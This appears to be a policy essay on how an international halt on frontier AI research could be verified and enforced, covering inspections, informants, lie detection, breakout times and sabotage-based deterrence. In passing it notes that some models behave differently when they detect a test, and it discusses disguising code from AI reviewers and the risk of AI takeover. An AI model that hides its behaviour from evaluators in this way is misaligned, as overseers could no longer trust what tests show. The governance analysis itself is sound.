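In the simple model, starting the pause late helps a covert programme in two ways. The programme begins closer to the dangerous capability, and it already has AI systems that can do much of its research. Suppose it is a factor of ten away instead of a thousand and works at 30 per cent of the old pace. At the threefold rate, it then needs seven years with no public results to read, and about two with a 67 per cent leak. Delaying a full halt is especially harmful. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year and the programme's hidden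 share of the chips stays the same, each year governments wait before signing saves a team working at 10 per cent of the old pace about 21 years of research.

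## How could a ban on research itself be checked?

MIRI's halt would ban some research as well as large training runs. Inspectors would have to look for work that leaves far fewer traces than a stock of chips, since a better training method may start as a few lines in a notebook.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures that could help verify a ban on research. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban, despite having also helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which might lead one to expect a favourable verdict.

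### Why research is harder to check than chips

Much of the research in Barnett's catalogue needed only a handful of chips, fewer than MIRI's draft lets people keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and inspectors who found a cluster would still have to learn what its owner was doing with it.

Banned experiments can closely resemble permitted ones. Suppose one team trains a small model to read medical scans, which the draft allows, and another uses a model of the same size to test a better general training method, which it might ban. Both teams could use the same chips and software and most of the same code. Power sensors would show almost no difference, and the same people might work on both projects.

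The second team is easier to detect if it has to confirm its method on a large model, because that takes more chips, and harder to detect if AI systems do the research, because fewer people then know about it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI can do much of the research before an agreement begins.

### What MIRI's draft requires

Scher and colleagues would have each country create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work close to the banned areas, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Their draft doesn't make individual researchers register. In a later paper, Scher goes further and expects high-risk organisations and people to declare themselves to inspectors, including companies such as OpenAI, which could still sell access to existing models.

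The list of people to watch could be fairly short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

Under the draft, the United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, monitor where those people work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft doesn't list the questions interviewers may ask, but Scher describes the purpose as finding out whether someone has done banned research since the rules took effect. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

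Anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The list would initially cover all the major known methods. MIRI says that an unapproved method would be evidence of banned research. A covert team therefore couldn't scale up a secret discovery in a declared data centre without risking detection, though it could still use its own hidden chips.

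The draft forbids retaliation against informants and their families, and voids any contract that would stop informants from reporting a violation. Informants could report anonymously, and member countries would offer them asylum and safe passage. According to Scher and colleagues, nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection.

Criminal penalties would probably deter many companies and academics. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is of little use for judging a state programme, because a government is unlikely to prosecute people for work it has ordered. The draft therefore allows the United States and China to carry out their own verification using their intelligence agencies.

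The draft agreement also provides for up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other countries may search people and vehicles that leave. But the agreement's Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. As written, this seems to let either of them block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspections, gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested one. Even a prompt inspection may find little evidence of research, since staff can erase their files in much less than a day.

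### Following and questioning researchers

Inspectors could watch for well-known researchers who vanish from public life or take vague jobs at the same institute, and begin their investigation there. MIRI's gut estimate is that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it. If so, those 500 would be well worth watching, but everyone else could still sustain a third of the present rate. Over a decade, a state could also train new researchers whom inspectors had never tracked.

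Many absences would be innocent, particularly after a ban put thousands of people out of work. If each year 5 per cent of the 5,000 technical staff took jobs that inspectors couldn't check, that would be 250 people, as many as a whole covert programme might employ. Governments could reduce this number by helping researchers find other work. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists, partly to give them less reason to sell their skills.

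Monitoring publications is more useful for catching open violations of a ban than covert ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI. Some researchers might defy a ban for ideological reasons and post their results online. A covert team would publish nothing incriminating, and under a halt its silence wouldn't stand out.

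Inspectors could interview researchers about what they are working on, who pays for it and which computers they use, then compare their answers with those of colleagues. But a state could coach its staff beforehand, and the official who attends to prevent misconduct might frighten a witness into silence. People in one compartment of a secret programme may also not know what the other compartments are doing.

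Interviews could still help informants reach inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a determined state might stop its employees from contacting inspectors, and suggests regular in-person meetings as a remedy. If inspectors routinely met everyone on the list, an informant wouldn't have to attract attention by asking for a meeting.

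### Rewards and asylum for informants

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding covert projects. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 200 would then have an 87 per cent chance of being reported each year, but a team of 20 would have only an 18 per cent chance. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade detection by whistleblowers. AI systems that can do research would make it easier to keep a team small.

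The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1 per cent is much too high for a well-guarded state secret. At that rate, even a team of 200 would almost certainly have produced an informant within seventeen years, and the Soviet programme was very large. However, no treaty promised its staff asylum, and leaving the country was difficult. An offer of asylum would do most for people who can travel, and a covert programme would probably try not to employ them.

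Financial rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three informants exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The company settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

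These informants lived in a country whose government wanted their evidence, but an engineer who reports a covert state programme is accusing the government that controls the police. A treaty violation also produces no fine to fund a reward, so other countries would have to pay it. Large rewards would attract some false reports. MIRI's draft doesn't require rewards, since a state may see a reward as paying its citizens to betray it.

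Some people with the right skills might report a covert project without being paid. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. A covert programme would probably avoid hiring these employees, but it couldn't screen out people who become worried only after they see the work.

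### Experiment logs and unexplained gains

Inspectors could read the records of experiments at declared sites. Even a banned project tends to leave such records, because researchers need notes and code to keep track of their work. Scher suggests that AI systems could read a company's code and logs and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Companies could also register their research plans in advance. An unregistered project would then be suspicious in itself, and its managers would find it harder to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

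Audits depend on inspectors getting the real records. A company could show them one version of its code and run another, or disguise the code to fool an AI reviewer. Wasil and colleagues mention a simpler evasion, which is to do the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Employees could sign statements that their company does no banned research, as American executives do for financial accounts, but Scher thinks a highly competent cheater would get round this easily. Audits of declared companies would therefore catch a careless manager more often than a government project at a secret site.

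Inspectors could also look for results that the declared research can't explain. If a country's models suddenly improved a lot without more training compute, somebody might have found a better method. But developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. Scher treats unexpected gains only as a reason to investigate.

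Military systems would be even harder to interpret. A drone that suddenly performs much better might have a secret new model, or just better sensors and an old model that engineers have adapted well. Its owner would be reluctant to let a rival examine it. A careful covert programme would also keep its best model out of products and weapons until it had a reason to reveal it, so the research would already have succeeded by the time inspectors noticed the gain.

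### Lie detection

Reliable lie detection would solve several of these problems, because inspectors could ask people whether they knew of a covert project. In *AI 2040*, agreements become much more stable once lie detectors work well, since anyone who wants to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test.

Polygraph tests are a poor way to check a ban on research. They record signs of stress during questioning, such as changes in breathing, pulse and sweating, which a truthful person may show and a practised liar may not. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take the tests, but Scher cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council to argue that scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

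Screening is especially difficult because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, of whom 100 work for a covert programme, with a method that catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 10 per cent of truthful people. It would flag 570 people, of whom 80 are covert researchers and 490 are innocent. If there were no covert programme, it would still flag 500. Inspectors could hardly tell the two situations apart unless they knew the test's error rate very precisely.

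A detector that caught 95 per cent of liars and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of truthful people would be far more useful. In the same example, it would flag 95 covert researchers and 49 innocent ones. If no programme existed, it would flag 50 people, all innocent. Researchers have tried to improve on the polygraph with brain scans and with software that analyses faces, voices or wording. But volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little at stake, so they are a poor substitute for trained officials protecting a state secret. To trust a new method, inspectors would need to know how it performs on people who have practised beating it.

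Better AI might produce a reliable lie detector by 2040, but this forecast is speculative. Even a perfect detector would only show whether people believe what they are saying, so a government could defeat it by sending officials who knew nothing about the programme. It could also refuse the test for anyone who knew other military secrets. And a detector that became available in the late 2030s would not help expose a covert programme in its first few years. For now, Scher's suggestion to use weak signals as prompts for further investigation is more realistic, provided that nobody treats a failed test as proof.

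### A trial before anyone relies on it

Governments could measure how well these methods work before relying on them for their security. As future work, Wasil and colleagues propose a paper exercise in which one group thinks of ways to hide a project, another looks for ways to detect it, and the first then tries to evade those methods. The exercise would be cheap and could expose obvious gaps, but it couldn't measure how often inspectors would succeed.

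A trial could test how well inspectors detect banned research. Suppose American and Chinese officials choose a harmless subject, such as new methods for training chess programs, and 60 volunteer laboratories agree to stop working on it for six months. A referee secretly tells 20 of them to continue and hide the work. The inspectors, who don't know how many laboratories are cheating, conduct interviews, examine logs and receive tips. For each laboratory they accuse, they record the date of the first accusation.

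If inspectors in a trial find 16 of the 20 hidden projects, their hit rate is 80 per cent. With so few projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If they also accuse four of the 40 honest laboratories, the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The estimate of time to detection has to account for the four missed projects, because averaging only the other 16 would make the search look faster than it was. The organisers could then repeat the trial without interviews or without access to logs to see how much each contributes.

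IFP has recommended that national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification, so these institutes could be suitable hosts for a trial. A trial would still be easier than the real task, because it would last six months rather than a decade, the people hiding a chess program would not fear prison, and informants would risk nothing by reporting it. Most seriously, a state that planned to cheat later could deliberately hide its projects badly, to make the inspectors overconfident and keep its best methods secret.

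Sting operations would test informants under more realistic conditions. Scher suggests that officials could pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join. They could also count how many researchers report the approach, to estimate roughly how likely a real recruiter is to be exposed. Scientists might reasonably resent this and then trust inspectors less.

MIRI also discusses a supervised "shadow" project, which would try to make as much progress as a covert team could with the same number of chips. This would give inspectors a better idea of what a covert team might have achieved and what to look for. But the shadow project could create dangerous methods, which might leak. MIRI has mixed feelings about the idea and leaves the decision to negotiators.

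### Academic freedom and surveillance

Many scientists would object to being watched this way even if it worked. Foreign officials could question them about their research, and their own government would keep track of their jobs. Scher also lists monitoring software on work computers, and secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their own devices.

Vague rules would make this worse. MIRI admits that it doesn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research, and its draft would let an international body change the boundary later. Researchers might avoid permitted subjects that looked too close to banned ones, and universities might do the same to avoid inspections. The ban could therefore suppress far more research than intended. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression. For example, a government could accuse a troublesome professor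 of banned research and use the treaty as an excuse to seize their files.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled AI development carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could give a handful of people control of superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency about how governments use the verification system. Scher would have software do most of the checking and involve people only when it finds something suspicious. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

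The reply is most persuasive to readers who already think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Others may doubt that the danger justifies monitoring thousands of scientists who have done nothing wrong. The limits are also likely to weaken under pressure. MIRI expects that governments would adopt more invasive measures if mild ones failed to reassure other countries, and they may well fail because small research projects are so hard to find.

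Plan A would need less of this checking while most research remained legal and took place openly at declared sites, because inspectors wouldn't have to keep thousands of scientists away from general AI research. But they would still have to look for covert projects, and the lie detectors that the AI Futures Project hopes for would be more intrusive than reading a laboratory's code. A government could also use them on its own citizens for purposes unrelated to AI.

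## Would a violation be stopped in time?

Finding a covert programme helps only if other governments can still stop it. They have to notice the violation, satisfy themselves that it is real, and end it before the violator reaches the capability that the agreement exists to prevent. The time a violator needs to get there is called the breakout time, so enforcement works only if

time to detect + time to establish + time to stop < breakout time

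with every period counted from the day the violation begins. A violation can also become irreversible before the programme has used its new model for anything. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a regime that detects a training run only after the violator has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". A copy of the weights fits on a few disks, and bombing the data centre afterwards won't get it back.

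### A slow breakout and a fast one

The hidden programme in the earlier example needed 15 years to reach superintelligence. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, and other governments then take a year to establish the facts and six months to shut it down. To stop it in time, inspectors must find it within thirteen and a half years, and they have a 76 per cent chance of doing so. If permitted algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the programme would reach superintelligence in only about seven years, and the chance of stopping it would fall to 44 per cent. The 18 months between discovery and shutdown lower the chance by three percentage points in the first case and eight in the second.

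A fast breakout would probably start in a declared data centre, where the chips already are. Suppose a government locks the inspectors out of a site with 100,000 H100e and starts a banned run. Everyone would know within minutes, but at the rate used earlier, the run would pass MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. Under the ordinary procedure in MIRI's draft, the accused government would have five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council then called an inspection, the government would have another 24 hours to open the site. In those six days the data centre could perform about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5.

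Repeating GPT-5 wouldn't endanger the world, but a large country has many data centres that could do it, and better algorithms would get more out of each one. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision. Quick detection is therefore of little use in a fast breakout unless somebody can cut the power before the procedure finishes.

### From a question to an air strike

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of a violation first notifies it, asks for an explanation and informs the Executive Council. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to answer, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or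 recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for forcible measures, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Force is meant to be a last resort, after trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, governments may skip these steps. They also don't need the Council's permission, because the draft lets any member act on "credible evidence" that another state is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to. The attacker must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

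Enforcement between the United States and China would depend almost entirely on this right to act alone, because either could block a finding against itself in the Council, just as it could block an inspection. They could enforce the agreement together against a third country. But if one of them violated it, the other would have to choose between protesting and attacking, and a promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep once missiles had hit a data centre.

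Scher and colleagues cite precedents for coercion, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, faced sanctions but kept its weapons. These cases suggest powerful countries will use force to stop a weaker one, but they don't show that either superpower would use it against the other.

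MIRI expects leaders to be more willing to act, and less tempted to cheat, once they understand the danger. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, so the most likely cheater is one that doesn't. Such a government may also doubt that its rivals would start a war over a violation.

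### How sure would a government need to be?

Most evidence of a covert programme would be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular state is cheating, and that inspectors have an indicator, such as unexplained electricity use, that flags 70 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant states. If the indicator flags this state, the chance that it is cheating is

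(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, the indicator would flag 70 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 compliant states. A government that bombed on this evidence alone would be attacking an innocent country about four times in ten.

Requiring more indicators makes a false alarm less likely but lets more cheats escape. The table assumes that the indicators are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

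| Flags required | Cheats flagged, of 100 | Compliant states flagged, of 900 | Chance that a flagged state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Two | 49 | 2 | 96% |
| Three | 34 | fewer than 1 | 99.7% |

In practice, indicators are often wrong in the same cases. A guarded military base with its own power station might look suspicious on satellite images and in electricity records for the same innocent reason, so the second flag would add very little evidence.

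Governments would also start with different levels of suspicion. If a rival put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent and a neutral country put it at 2 per cent, the same single flag would raise their estimates to 86 per cent and 22 per cent respectively. Both would be reasoning correctly, but the rival would want sanctions and the neutral country would want to wait.

Better instruments can narrow this disagreement, but they can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Daley recommends that governments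 agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what would follow from it, and that a jointly trusted panel assess claims about possible evasion.

The proof required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One flag is enough to justify a question, and 61 per cent is ample for an inspection. Sanctions hurt many people and work slowly, so other countries would probably want tangible evidence before joining in, such as undeclared chips, purchase records or a refusal to admit inspectors. Sabotage requires knowing which machines are doing the banned work, since attacking the wrong ones would warn the violator without stopping the work. Before an air strike, a government should also have good evidence that the programme is close to a dangerous capability, that no slower measure would work in time, and that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, but it would seldom have all of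 this.

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might reject such demanding standards. If a justified response prevents harm B and a mistaken one causes harm C, acting is better on average when the chance of cheating exceeds

C / (B + C)

If B is 100 times C, this threshold is about 1 per cent. But there is still a 3.4 per cent chance that a state the indicator has *not* flagged is cheating, so the rule would justify bombing that state too. The rule leaves out whether the strike would work, and it understates C when the target has nuclear weapons and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war. It also treats the choice as bomb now or never, although an inspection might resolve the doubt in a day. If the breakout time were very short, governments could not check first, and would be more likely both to attack innocent states and to let guilty ones finish.

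### Sabotage without a treaty

States might sabotage each other's AI projects even if they never signed an agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

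A rival has two reasons to strike the leading state's AI project, according to Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. The leading state might lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. AI projects are also easy to damage, because they depend on large computing sites and on software that hackers can attack. Saboteurs could spoil a training run, recruit an insider or, in extreme cases, bomb a computing site.

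*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument for deterrence into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China would therefore resort to sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. All three must be true for the threat of sabotage to stop an American project.

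The first claim requires China to see the danger coming. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a laboratory can make a breakthrough on the same chips it used to answer customers' questions the day before. A rival might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acted on rumours.

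Covert programmes are also hard to sabotage. A state can't bomb a site it hasn't found, and a programme spread over 50 small sites might survive the loss of several. The state could instead destroy the cheater's declared data centres as punishment. The threat of this might deter a government from starting a covert programme, but a strike on declared sites wouldn't stop the hidden chips of a programme already under way.

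The third claim is the most doubtful. A government that believed it was months from a decisive advantage might harden its data centres, retaliate or speed up. China would have to expect the United States to yield, and the United States would have to believe that China would strike. Each could be wrong about the other, and an attack on the territory of a nuclear power would be very dangerous.

Plan A is meant to make the threat more reliable by agreement. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the chips in them need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres. The targets are known and lie outside the owner's territory, which partly answers the objections about hidden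 targets and escalation. But the plan doesn't cover chips that were never declared.

### If the agreement collapses

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that Plan A would make a later race much faster because it holds back algorithms from about 2030 but keeps adding chips. He calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

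Banned methods would also accumulate, and a defector could use them immediately because companies would already have published them. By the late 2030s, several countries and companies would have enough chips to attempt this, and each might be tempted to defect first for fear that another would.

If a breakout took two weeks, the six days that MIRI's draft allows for an explanation and access would leave eight days for everything else. If it took less than a day, the violator would finish before inspectors had the right to enter. Davidson doubts that detection would be reliable at this speed when the violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, or sent troops to defend the data centres.

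Davidson worries most that the other side would choose not to carry out its threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. China might not even improve its position. Under Plan A it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but after the strikes, the chips each country keeps safe in storage would leave it with a tenth as much. A president who had come to doubt the danger of superintelligence would have strong reasons to race instead. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would then cause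 a catastrophe that nobody could stop.

How serious the objection is depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up does little additional harm. If a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, Plan A might supply what was missing and make it possible.

MIRI's halt has a milder version of the problem, because it lets factories keep making chips for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which could make a breakout take a decade or more. They decided that the benefit didn't clearly outweigh the drawbacks, since they think inspectors can monitor the chips. Before leaving, a country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state preparing to race, as the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear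 testing in 1961, would be unlikely to do either. The draft mentions but doesn't adopt stronger safeguards, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

### Limiting chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to stop the growth in chips and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal broke down, the race would start with far less hardware. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since they can add data centres later but would find it very hard to tear down valuable ones. Davidson leans towards starting this way but is not sure it is safer.

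The AI Futures Project replies that covert projects can obtain the open parties' algorithms but not their computing power. Its own figures strongly support this. If the open parties' chips increase 100-fold by 2033, a hidden stock's share of the world's computing power falls from 0.25 per cent to about 0.0025 per cent. If the chips stay fixed and algorithms improve instead, the hidden share stays the same and much of the improvement leaks. More chips also let companies build capable systems without resorting to neuralese, a form of model reasoning that humans can't read. Davidson accepts both points and suggests that the leaks could be reduced by tightening security and by developing algorithms that work only on very large or specialised hardware.

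One side worries mostly about a hidden programme with a small fixed stock of chips, and the other about a declared party that defects. Adding chips protects against the hidden programme but makes a defecting party more dangerous. The choice depends largely on whether governments could shut down a declared data centre within hours, which they could test before building a hundred times as many chips.

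Davidson also worries that shared research would remove the lead that gives the country ahead time to be cautious. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. American laboratories could spend those months testing a dangerous model. Under Plan A, China would have the same algorithms and nearly as many chips, so if the deal collapsed, neither side could slow down without falling behind. China might also win the race, which Davidson fears could end in a single global dictatorship. But a country might not use its lead for safety, and Davidson thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

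### What publication does to deterrence

A covert team can save time by reading published results, which leaves inspectors that much less time to catch it. In the earlier model, the time lost could be as much as 55 years.

But publication also lets the compliant parties keep pace, so they have less reason to panic when they find a hidden site. The argument for preventive sabotage depends on one country having superintelligence while others have nothing comparable, which is less likely if everyone can read the research. Open research could therefore make a false alarm less likely to end in an attack, though none of this helps if a single misaligned system is enough to kill everyone.

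Published research also helps governments estimate how long they have to respond. If they know which methods are public and roughly how many chips are missing, they can work out the least that a competent covert team should be able to do. They would still have to guess what the team had discovered itself.

A single published result could change this estimate overnight. The AI Futures Project imagines a company under Plan A that sees a way to build AI that learns on the job from little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once and debate in public whether to allow it. The method would be enormously valuable, but it would undermine safety cases that rely on testing a model before release, and it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Regulators could forbid it in every declared data centre while hidden teams were already trying it. If governments allow such a method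 to be published, they should also speed up inspections, because publication may shorten the breakout time of every hidden programme.
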